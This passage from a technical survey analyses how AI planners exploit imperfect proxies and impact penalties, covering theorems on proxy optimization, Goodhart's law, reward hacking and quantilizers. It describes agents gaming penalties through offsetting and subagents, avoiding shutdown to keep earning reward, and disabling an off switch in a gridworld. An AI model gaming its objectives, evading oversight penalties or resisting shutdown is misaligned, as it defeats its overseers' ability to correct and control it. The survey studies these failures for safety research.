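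$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j,$$

where $e_i$ is one unit of attribute $i$, is feasible and has a higher proxy utility. So the robot would not have settled at $s^*$.

As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, this alone need not be bad, since the gains in the mentioned attributes might make up for the losses. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which they don't. For every utility level $u$, the set of states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and have utility of at least $u$ must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below $u$. At least one unmentioned attribute must also be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, the robot eventually drives utility below any given level, whatever optimization method it uses. The compactness condition holds, for example, if $U$ and $C$ are sums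 of separate terms for each attribute, each attribute's marginal utility keeps shrinking relative to its marginal effect on $C$ as the attribute increases, and that marginal effect never falls towards zero.

The model's example is a system that recommends content and has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy includes. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement. The system then ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and nothing for the others, a total of about 14.1, whereas an even split of 5 each would give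 20. A platform that started at 3, 3, 5 and 5 had a total of 16, so optimizing the proxy lowered its utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an impact-minimizing robot, which has to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The designer sets the proxy to the true utility with the unmentioned attributes fixed at those values. In every state the robot can then reach, the proxy equals the true utility, so raising one raises the other. The result supports impact penalties, but it assumes the robot can keep attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them for it. They call this a fundamentally difficult problem.

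A penalty computed on an abstraction holds only the tracked attributes constant, which can increase the damage to the others. A robot with no penalty can take the resources for its task from any attribute outside its reward. When a heavy penalty protects most of those attributes, the robot can avoid a large penalty only by taking resources from the ones that the model leaves out. The exchange in the theorem's proof still applies here, although the theorem itself does not apply directly, since a penalty for deviation is not a utility that increases in each attribute. If the robot can raise its reward or lower its penalty by giving up some of an untracked attribute, it has not yet reached its highest score.

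### When there is nothing to trade

A planner is pushed toward hidden effects only if it gains something by harming the untracked variable. In the proof of Theorem 1, this gain follows from the assumption that $C$ increases in every attribute. If lowering attribute $k$ freed no resources, the robot would have no reason to lower it or to protect it. Similarly, in the tank example, if the truck didn't use up a container, its penalty would be zero, and it would score 10 against the dump's 9 at every weight.

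A larger tank makes the dependence easier to see. Suppose it holds 10 barrels of waste, and the robot trucks $x$ of them and dumps $y = 10 - x$. Each method gets harder as the volume grows, at a cost of $x^2/2$ and $y^2/2$, and every trucked barrel uses up a container, for a penalty of $\beta$. The robot minimizes

$$\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(10-x)^2}{2} + \beta x$$

which gives $y = 5 + \beta/2$. It dumps 5 barrels without a penalty, 7 at $\beta = 4$ and all 10 once $\beta$ reaches 10. Trucking and dumping are substitutes here, because the robot has to get rid of all the waste one way or the other. If they were separate jobs with separate rewards and costs, $\beta$ would change only the trucking, and the well would be no worse off. And if every trucked barrel leaked a little into the well and dumping were impossible, a penalty on containers would protect the well too, although it isn't in the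 model.

Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, measured this kind of substitution in American factories under the Clean Air Act, which limits air pollution but not what goes into rivers. Regulated plants increased their water emissions by 105 percent, and their ratio of water to air emissions rose by 177 percent. In a 2016 working paper version, Gibson cites a newspaper report on a power plant that had faced lawsuits over air quality. The plant installed scrubbers, which spray water and chemicals into the exhaust, and dumped the resulting liquid into the Allegheny River. Firms also moved pollution between sites. When an average plant came under regulation, air emissions at the same firm's unregulated plants rose by 13 percent, which offset 57 percent of the reduction.

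In the simplest version of Gibson's model, the ratio of water emissions $W$ to air emissions $A$ depends on their relative price to the firm:

$$\frac{W}{A} = \left(k\,\frac{p_A}{p_W}\right)^{\sigma}$$

Here $k$ is a constant that depends on technology. If $\sigma$ is positive, the two kinds of pollution are substitutes, and a higher price on air emissions raises the ratio. If $\sigma$ is negative, they are complements, and the ratio falls. A regulated plant may also produce less, so water pollution can fall even while the ratio rises.

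Three earlier studies, of chlorinated solvents, the iron and steel industry and chemical manufacturers, found no such shift in response to the Clean Air Act. Gibson argues that regulators concentrate on plants near the monitors that record a violation, so an average over all the plants in a county mixes the few under pressure with many that aren't. Other laws cover some water pollution, but the list of priority pollutants under the Clean Water Act has 126 chemicals, while Gibson's data contain 689. The study measures emissions and not their overall effect on society, so it doesn't settle whether the shift did more harm than the cleaner air did good. It does confirm that firms with no wish to pollute rivers will pollute them more when polluting the air gets expensive.

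### Proxies that leave nothing out

A model that included every variable would remove the blind spots, but the planner could still go wrong. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only what Neth calls *subset proxies*, which depend on only some of the features that matter. A proxy could also depend on all the right features but give them the wrong weights, or depend on different features that only correlate with the right ones.

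Neth has two further objections, both to Theorem 2. First, the theorem requires that features the proxy doesn't mention can fall very low, and sometimes they can't. Suppose that utility is $x + y$, neither feature can go below 0, and resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. A robot that maximizes $x$ alone ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at 0. If both features began at 3, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if both began at 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Second, the compactness condition rules out every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail for those functions too.

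Neth therefore proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. By Theorem 1, fully optimizing the proxy then leaves things worse than they were. This fits the well better than Theorem 2 does, because there is a limit to how dirty a well can get. The condition depends on whether people prefer a full tank and a clean well to an empty tank and a fouled one. If they do, a robot that does nothing is better than one that dumps, but the abstract penalty never makes the robot do nothing.

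In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (August 2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues took up Neth's point about the kinds of proxy. They define a *tradeoff proxy*, which increases in every attribute people care about but may weigh the attributes differently than people do. They prove that, if the set of feasible states is bounded, a tradeoff proxy that drives human value down to $\eta$ or below exists exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has a value of at most $\eta$ to people. The frontier consists of the feasible states in which one can't raise any attribute without lowering another. In their example, a restaurant's AI agent optimizes a proxy that increases in both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some such proxy, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

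The eight-state model of the tank has weights of this kind. It includes the well but penalizes a fouled well no more than a used container. If the reward were 10 for dumping and 9 for using the truck, the robot would dump even with this complete model. The cause would be indifference to the well rather than pressure from the penalty, because the robot would also dump without the penalty.

Cross and colleagues also ask how much an agent's values can safely differ from people's values. In one example, two trains are approaching a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Unnecessary turns slow the trains, and the trains crash if both turn.

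| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings, and a strong optimizer still causes the crash. In general, if people regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it disagrees with them about only one state. One such proxy gives the worst state the highest value. A junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, so a test that allowed even one error in a million could pass such an agent.

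These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and note that one of their constructions, for continuous worlds, isn't particularly natural. An abstraction's errors are less arbitrary, because it gives every state in a cell the same value, including states much worse than the rest. Even if only a tiny share of states have a wrong value, the planner may have a reason to end up in one of them, as it does when the alternative is to use up a container.

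### Loopholes in a complete description

Some ways around an impact penalty would work even if the model recorded every detail of the world correctly. One is *offsetting*, in which the agent reverses the effects of its own actions to get closer to the baseline, for example by putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. The model tracks the vase throughout, and the fault is in the baseline. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between the consequences of a task, which the agent should leave alone, and steps along the way, such as opening a door, which it often should reverse. They find that the existing baselines allow both kinds of reversal or neither.

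Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept other side effects. Some tasks also have no clear point of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task has a reason to avoid being switched off. For tasks with a definite goal, Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to identify the effects of reaching it, and forbidding the agent to interfere with those effects.

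An agent can also build a second agent to help it. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains how this undermines penalties based on what an agent could do. Under attainable utility, for example, the agent can program its helper to keep the agent's prospects on the auxiliary goals unchanged whenever the agent pursues them, and to act freely otherwise. This keeps the agent's measured prospects the same and the penalty small. Because the agent never actually pursues those goals, the helper can act with far fewer restrictions. The post describes this as one case of a wider problem: if a penalty depends on an agent's possible future actions, the agent can reduce it by restricting those actions in advance.

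An agent can use a helper to become more powerful than an impact penalty should allow, but not to hide a loss of its own abilities. *Subagents and impact measures* therefore concludes that helpers undermine the purpose of attainable utility, which is to limit an agent's power, more than that of relative reachability, which is to keep options open. A finer abstraction would not fix either penalty, because the penalty would still measure only what the first agent could do, even if the model contained every part of the helper and every line of its program.

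## Goodhart's law and the exploitation of imperfect models

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Discussions of Goodhart's law in AI usually treat the task reward as the proxy and an impact penalty as one of the remedies. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* lists impact measures as a way to add a term for preferences that the reward omits. The waste tank is also an example of Goodhart's law, but there the penalty is itself the proxy. The designer wants the robot to do little lasting damage, and the penalty measures only the damage recorded in a model that leaves out the well. The robot can therefore go wrong even if the task reward is exactly right.

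### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who wants a high value of a goal $G(s)$ but can act only on a metric $M(s)$, and so allows only states where $M(s)$ is above some threshold. For an impact penalty, $G$ is minus the concrete penalty and $M$ is minus the abstract one. The paper distinguishes four ways the link between $M$ and $G$ can break.

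*Regressional* Goodhart happens with any imprecise metric. In the simplest model, $M$ is $G$ plus random noise, so a state with a very high $M$ probably has a good $G$ and some lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tank shows the same pattern. The abstract penalty is $3/8$ too low for the dump and $1/8$ too high for the truck, and the robot under a heavy penalty picks the dump. But this error is the same every time, so more data on the tank and the container won't average it out as it would random noise. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for noise. With the tank, though, marking down every good score by the same proportion would leave the dump in first place.

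The harm from regressional Goodhart depends on how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model $M = G + \xi$, where the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$, and finds only a weak effect if $\xi$ is normally distributed. If $\xi$ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, $M$ and $G$ are negatively correlated among the highest values of $M$. Hidden damage could have such a tail if most plans do not affect the well and a few ruin it.

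*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection leads to states where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for. The box in the corner is a good example too. The model includes a way to move the box back, which really exists while the box is by the wall but retrievable, and is false only once the box is stuck. *Classifying specification problems* counts all side effects as extremal, because the proxy does not change along some dimension, such as whether a vase is broken. A penalty computed without the well likewise does not change with the state of the well. But the dump leads to an unusual state only if the plant's operators had always used the truck. If they had occasionally dumped waste, the penalty would have been wrong in ordinary operation too. The post leaves the line between regressional and extremal effects uncertain.

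*Causal* Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. A planner who builds many windmills because of a wind-speed model may slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. In one variant, *metric manipulation*, the regulator changes only the metric, like a teacher who alters test scores. The robot does something similar if it refills the tank after dumping. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, refilling lowers the measured penalty from about 0.07 to zero but leaves the well unchanged.

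*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second agent with its own goals. An example would be a waste contractor who knew that the model omitted the well and built a cheap drain for the robot to find. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the *cobra effect*, named after a story in which colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In their model, the regulator adds the metric to the agent's goal, and the agent then changes some factor that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. An impact penalty has the same formula, with the task reward as the agent's original goal and the well as the neglected factor, except that the robot's designer supplied both parts of the goal. Whether the tank is an adversarial or a causal case therefore depends on whether one counts the planner as an agent or as the designer's tool. *Scaling Laws for Reward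 Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" more loosely, for any policy that actively manipulates its proxy.

An untracked variable comes closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call an *ignored additional cause*, where the goal depends on the metric and on something else. They place this case within their four existing kinds of Goodhart effect. If the ignored factor behaves like ordinary error, it makes the regressional effect worse, and if it behaves differently, the result is extremal. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for describing what a planner did with an untracked variable than for finding one.

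### Hackable rewards and simplifications

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare rankings instead of correlations. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

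Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and raising one total can never lower the other.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1 and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the true reward and the proxy are an unhackable pair. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, it wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding every room's value to 1 can cause the same kind of error. This is harmless if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone. They conclude that a proxy can omit details as long as all of them together matter less than any detail it keeps.

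A *simplification* is a proxy that turns at least one of the true reward's strict preferences between policies into a tie. It keeps every tie in the true reward and never reverses a preference.

Merging states erases the distinctions between them, but it also changes the penalties of plans that end in different cells. Leaving out the well changed the penalties for the truck and the dump from $3/8$ each to $1/2$ and 0, which separated two plans that had been tied. The effect on the whole score, reward minus penalty, depends on $\beta$, though doing nothing scores 0 throughout.

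| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Score with the well (truck, dump) | Score without the well (truck, dump) | Relation on these three plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.625, 8.625 | 9.5, 9 | same ranking |
| 2 | 9.25, 8.25 | 9, 9 | simplification |
| 4 | 8.5, 7.5 | 8, 9 | hackable |

The four-state score is a simplification only at the weight where the robot is about to switch. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea to prove that, on a finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They change the reward gradually until the preference between two policies reverses, and just before it does, the two policies must tie.

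Merging reliably gives a simplification in one case, when the full score is the abstract score minus a hidden loss, and the hidden losses of any two plans differ by less than the smallest gap between two unequal abstract scores. Hidden losses then can't reverse an abstract preference, so merging only creates ties. This is the same rule as in the cleaning robot example, and it is hard to meet for a designer who doesn't know the hidden losses.

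Even this fails for larger sets of policies. An open subset contains some policy together with every slight change to its action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open subset, any two non-constant reward functions that are unhackable on the set rank all its policies identically. This is because total reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, and two linear functions can agree on every comparison throughout a solid region only if they increase in the same direction. The result also covers the sets of all nearly optimal and all nearly deterministic policies.

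Randomizing between plans in the tank shows why. At $\beta = 1$, the two models rank the three plans in the same order. Suppose the robot instead uses the truck with probability 0.92 and otherwise does nothing. This policy scores higher than dumping when the model includes the well (8.86 against 8.63) but lower when it doesn't (8.74 against 9).

This reversal is harmless because a robot that maximizes either score at $\beta = 1$ uses the truck. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The reversed pair might also include a policy the agent would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a way to solve climate change, even if its proxy would undervalue one.

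### Reversed rankings in a world model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies this definition to mistakes about how the world works. It holds the reward fixed and compares two transition models, $T$ and $T'$, one of which may be the real world. They are *exploitable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi),$$

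so that a policy which looks like an improvement in the model is a mistake in the world. The main result is that on any set of policies containing an open subset, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. As with reward hacking, restricting the planner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help.

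The earlier proof doesn't apply here because total reward is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares the two models' gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy raises its value fastest. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small change to that policy raises its value in one model and lowers it in the other, which gives a reversed pair. If they point in the same direction everywhere, the two models rank all policies identically. Most of the proof establishes this last claim, using the fact that value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities.

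For finite sets of policies, the result is worse for transition models than for rewards. The paper describes a task with two states and three policies in which every possible transition model ranks the policies the same way, so no safe model with a different ranking exists. The paper leaves open which tasks allow such a model.

Since an error-free model is out of reach, the paper also asks how large the reversals can be. Two models are *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each way. Let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the model error, defined as the largest difference, over all states and actions, in the probability that the two models give to any set of next states. A planner with discount factor $\gamma$ has an effective horizon of $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. An existing bound states that the value of any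 one policy differs between the models by at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}.$$

If the models disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each way, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, which is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the *safe horizon*:

$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

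For a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the safe horizon is $0.75 + \sqrt{50.0625}$, or about 7.8 steps. An error of 0.0001 allows about 71 steps, so a model a hundred times as accurate extends the horizon about ninefold. At an error of 1, the square root equals $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, so the safe horizon is $1 + \varepsilon$, or 1.5 steps at the same tolerance.

No better general formula is possible, and the example that proves this involves an irreversible effect. An agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a trap, a state it can never leave. One of its two actions is safe, and the other has a chance $\delta$ of sending it into the trap. The two models disagree about which action is safe. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a horizon of 10 steps, the safe action is worth 10 and the risky one about 9.17, so if either model is correct, the other's value for each action is off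 by about 0.83.

### Does the theorem cover impact penalties?

The exploitability theorem, as stated, does not cover a reachability penalty. The theorem assumes the reward stays fixed while the transition model varies, but a reachability penalty is computed from the transition model. A false return path in the model therefore changes both the robot's predictions and its score.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers part of the problem. Suppose the designer has already computed the abstract penalty and attached it to each concrete state. The scores with the abstract and the concrete penalty are then two reward functions in the same real world. If they rank at least one pair of policies differently, and neither is constant, they are hackable on every set of policies that contains an open subset. The theorem applies only if the penalty depends on just the current state and action. A penalty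 with the starting state as its baseline meets this condition, but an inaction baseline changes over time, so the state would have to include a clock.

To extend the exploitability theorem to a planner that also predicts with the abstract model, one would first have to define both models on the same set of policies. The four-state planner chooses its actions by cell, so its policies contain no open subset of the policies on eight states. One could instead write the abstract model as a model of all the concrete states, in which dumping leaves the well unchanged. But then a robot that starts with a clean well never reaches a fouled one in the model, which violates the theorem's assumption that every state is reachable. Giving each state a small chance of being the starting state would fix this.

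One would then have to let the reward vary along with the transitions. The theorem about reversed rankings is stated for any two value functions, and the gradient argument doesn't seem to need a shared reward. If that argument holds without one, the remaining condition is that the full scores, including penalties, rank some policies differently. They might not, since an error in the predictions and an error in the penalty could cancel out.

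The safe horizon is harder to extend, because it needs a limit on how much the penalty changes when the model does. Discounted reachability satisfies

$$R(x; y) = \max_a \, \gamma_r \sum_z p(z \mid x, a)\, R(z; y)$$

for any two different states $x$ and $y$. All these values lie between 0 and 1, so a model error of $\delta$ changes the sum by at most $\delta$ at each step, and each reachability by at most $\gamma_r \delta/(1-\gamma_r)$ in total. For $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 0.09. Relative reachability compares two such values, so it could be wrong by 0.18, which the score then multiplies by $\beta$. Without discounting, no such limit exists. As with the averaged model of the box, a one-in-a-million chance of success per pull takes the penalty from $2/3$ to 0, although the model's error is only one in a million.

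Even with a complete extension, the designer would still have to measure $\delta$. In the eight-state version of the abstract model, dumping always leaves the well clean, but in the world dumping always fouls the well. The model error is therefore 1, and the safe horizon is barely longer than one step. A designer who checks only the tank and the container measures an error of 0, for which the formula allows an infinite horizon. A reversed pair of policies may also involve no hidden effect. To show that a planner would choose a hidden effect, someone would have to prove that the reversal concerns the planner's best plans and that the difference between them is an irreversible loss.

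### Limiting the optimizer

If some reversal is almost unavoidable, a designer can try to keep the planner from searching hard enough to use it. A *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, picks at random from the best few percent of a range of ordinary actions. MIRI, where Taylor worked, describes it in its summary *New paper* (2015) as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The designer supplies a base distribution, such as how often human operators take each action. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions by score and samples from the top 10 percent of the distribution, so it is at most ten times as likely as the operators to take any given action. If hidden effects can only do harm, the expected harm from them is at most ten times what the operators' actions would cause.

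This limit holds even if no one knows the hidden costs. Suppose the operators dump the waste one time in a thousand and otherwise use the truck. At $\beta = 4$, a maximizer in the four-state model always dumps, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer dumps 1 percent of the time. A 0.001-quantilizer always dumps, and so does a 0.1-quantilizer if the operators dump one time in ten.

Quantilizers therefore depend heavily on the base distribution, and according to MIRI they also behave poorly in repeated games. If the robot quantilizes each of ten moves separately at 0.1, some sequences of moves can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as they would be if the operators chose the moves. A quantilizer also misses good plans that nobody has tried. If treating the waste on site were cheap and harmless but no operator had ever done it, the robot would not do it either.

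Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the proxy underrates an action. Let $U$ be the explicit score and $I$ the part of the true score that it omits. If $I$ is never above $c$, and the demonstrations have an average $I$ of at least $-k$, a $q$-quantilizer's expected true score is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

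The four-state model overstates the truck's penalty, so it underrates the truck by $\beta/8$. At $\beta = 4$, this gives $c = 0.5$, which lowers the guarantee of a 0.1-quantilizer by 4.5 points, more than half of the truck's score of 8. If $I$ is bounded below but not above, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the demonstrations or maximizing $U$, not from quantilizing. If $I$ is unbounded in both directions, only imitation provides a guarantee.

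Carey tested quantilizers with deliberately flawed rewards on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. On all three, they achieved a higher true score than the agents that maximized the flawed reward. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the guarantee applied.

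A designer can also shorten the planning horizon, following the safe-horizon formula, to reduce the damage from trusting a wrong model. But the planner then gives little weight to late effects, even those its model predicts correctly, and permanent losses often come late. With a horizon of 7.8 steps, pollution that reaches the taps after 50 steps counts for about a thousandth of its full weight, even if the model includes both the well and the taps.

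In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) penalize departures from a base policy $\pi_0$. They assume that designers choose a proxy reward $\tilde R$ because it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ on the states and actions that $\pi_0$ visits. Reward hacking then means optimizing the proxy and getting a lower true reward than $\pi_0$ does. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when the cars drive like people. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimized average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left drivers stuck on the ramps.

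Let $\mu_\pi$ be the *occupancy measure* of a policy, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. The distance between two policies is the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

which grows very large if $\pi$ often does something that $\pi_0$ rarely does. Let $\Delta$ be the gain in true reward from switching from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$, in units of the true reward's standard deviation under $\pi_0$. Let $\tilde\Delta$ be the gain in proxy reward, in units of the proxy's standard deviation $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ under $\pi_0$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

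$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

A policy that makes the right-hand side positive is certainly better than the base policy. They therefore maximize the proxy reward minus $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

Suppose the tank's operators use the truck 90 percent of the time, do nothing 9.9 percent of the time and dump 0.1 percent of the time. At $\beta = 4$, the scores with and without the well have a correlation of about 0.9997 under this policy, although they rank the two ways of emptying the tank in opposite order. Always dumping has a $\chi^2$ of 999, which lowers its score from 9 to about 7.1. Always using the truck keeps almost all of its score of 8. The best policy under this objective uses the truck more than 99 percent of the time.

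In five simulated settings, Laidlaw and colleagues compared their method with optimizing the proxy alone. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) for the best penalty weight they tried.

| Setting | Proxy alone | Base policy | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
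| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model responses | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | 2.4 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

The penalty prevented hacking in every setting, but in the pandemic simulation it closed only a small part of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement over the base policy, and it gives no protection if the policy does something the base policy never does. The divergence also has no exact formula, so a neural network has to estimate it.

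Laidlaw and colleagues measure states as well as actions because small changes in action can lead to very different states. In the insulin simulation, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Penalizing only the difference in actions, the usual method for language models, did not improve on the base policy in that simulation.

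For hidden effects, $r$ is hard to calculate because it requires the true reward. If a designer compares the four-state score with measurements of only the tank and the container, the correlation is 1, and the formula sets the penalty to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues could choose the best weight for each simulation because they knew the true reward.

The divergence also depends on which states the occupancy measure counts. If it counts cells instead of concrete states, two policies that visit the same cells and take the same recorded actions have zero divergence, even if they affect the well differently. For example, a log that records only "tank emptied" doesn't distinguish using the truck from dumping. A quantilizer that copies whole concrete actions from the operators avoids this problem because it limits how often the robot dumps, even if nobody has written down what dumping does.

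## What experiments show

No published experiment appears to test directly whether an impact penalty fails when a designer computes it from a simplified state. A direct test would run the same planner with the same penalty in the same world, once with the full state and once with a coarser one, and measure the damage on the full state both times. Existing experiments each cover part of this comparison. Some use an impact penalty with the full state, and others remove a variable from the state but use a different penalty or none.

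A good test would also distinguish indifference from pressure by running both versions at many penalty weights, including zero. If damage is present at a weight of zero and stays the same as the weight rises, the penalty merely fails to prevent it. If damage rises with the weight under the coarse penalty but not under the full one, the coarse penalty is causing it. In the waste tank, for example, dumping begins at a weight of 2. A second world, in which the planner gains nothing by harming the untracked variable, would serve as a control, since damage there should not rise with the weight.

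### Gridworlds that leave nothing out

Krakovna and colleagues have in effect run the full-state half of this test in their sushi, vase and box worlds. They trained agents by trial and error over 10,000 episodes and averaged each result over 20 random seeds. They tested penalties based on relative reachability, attainable utility and plain *unreachability*, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. The table shows which penalties led to the desired behaviour.

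| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | yes | yes | no |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | yes | only undiscounted | no |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | yes | only undiscounted and counting only losses | yes |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | yes | sometimes, if counting only losses | yes |
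| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | yes | yes | no |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | yes | yes | yes |

Passing some of these tests is weak evidence that a penalty works. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in the vase world and 0.8 in the sushi world, so only the box world clearly separates a working penalty from a missing one. Unreachability with a starting-state baseline passes the sushi test because its penalty doesn't affect the agent's choices. The agent can never return to the start, whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1. A penalty that is always zero because of a bad abstraction could pass such a test in the same way.

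The agents had to learn which states they could reach. They began with a table in which no state led to any other, and added a route only after they had taken each of its steps. Any errors were therefore on the cautious side, because the agents treated a way back they had never tried as missing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agents did nothing, so the agents did not have to learn this.

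With merged states, the same learning rule would err in the other direction. If the table had a single entry for a box in the corner and a box that the agent can still push back, one successful push would create a false return path. Testing this in the box world would require changing only the table. But the test could show indifference at most, because an agent with no penalty already pushes the box into the corner. Showing pressure would require a world like the tank, where the best plan without a penalty is harmless.

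Krakovna and colleagues' method of choosing the penalty weight would also have to change. They tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best *performance*, a score that reflects the designer's true preferences and is hidden from the agent. In the four-state tank, this method would select 0.1, 0.3 or 1, because the robot still uses the truck at those weights. The penalty would then count as a success, even though it makes the robot dump at all five higher weights.

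A measure can miss an effect even when the state is complete. In a fourth world, the agent could disable its own off switch. With an inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility stopped it from doing so only when they counted gains as well as losses.

### Taking a feature away

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein came closer than anyone else to running the missing test. They removed features from the state and tested how well an agent still avoided damage, although their penalty comes from feedback about the damage and not from lost options. In one simulation, a robot pushes a box across a 15-by-15 grid as quickly as it can, with a penalty of 5 or 10 for pushing it over some surfaces, such as a rug. In the other, a car that drives fast through a puddle splashes water, for a penalty of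 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby.

The agent initially has no information about these penalties. It collects examples, either from a person or by exploring in a simulator, and fits a statistical model that predicts the penalty for each action. It then makes a new plan that minimizes the predicted penalty while keeping any loss on the task within a permitted limit, called the *slack*. When the model included the surface type, or the puddles and pedestrians, 500 random queries were enough to reduce the damage significantly.

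Saisubramanian and colleagues then removed these features, which have no bearing on the task itself. The box model now recorded only whether the robot was pushing the box, and the car model recorded only the car's speed. The agents learned less from the same feedback and were worse at avoiding damage.

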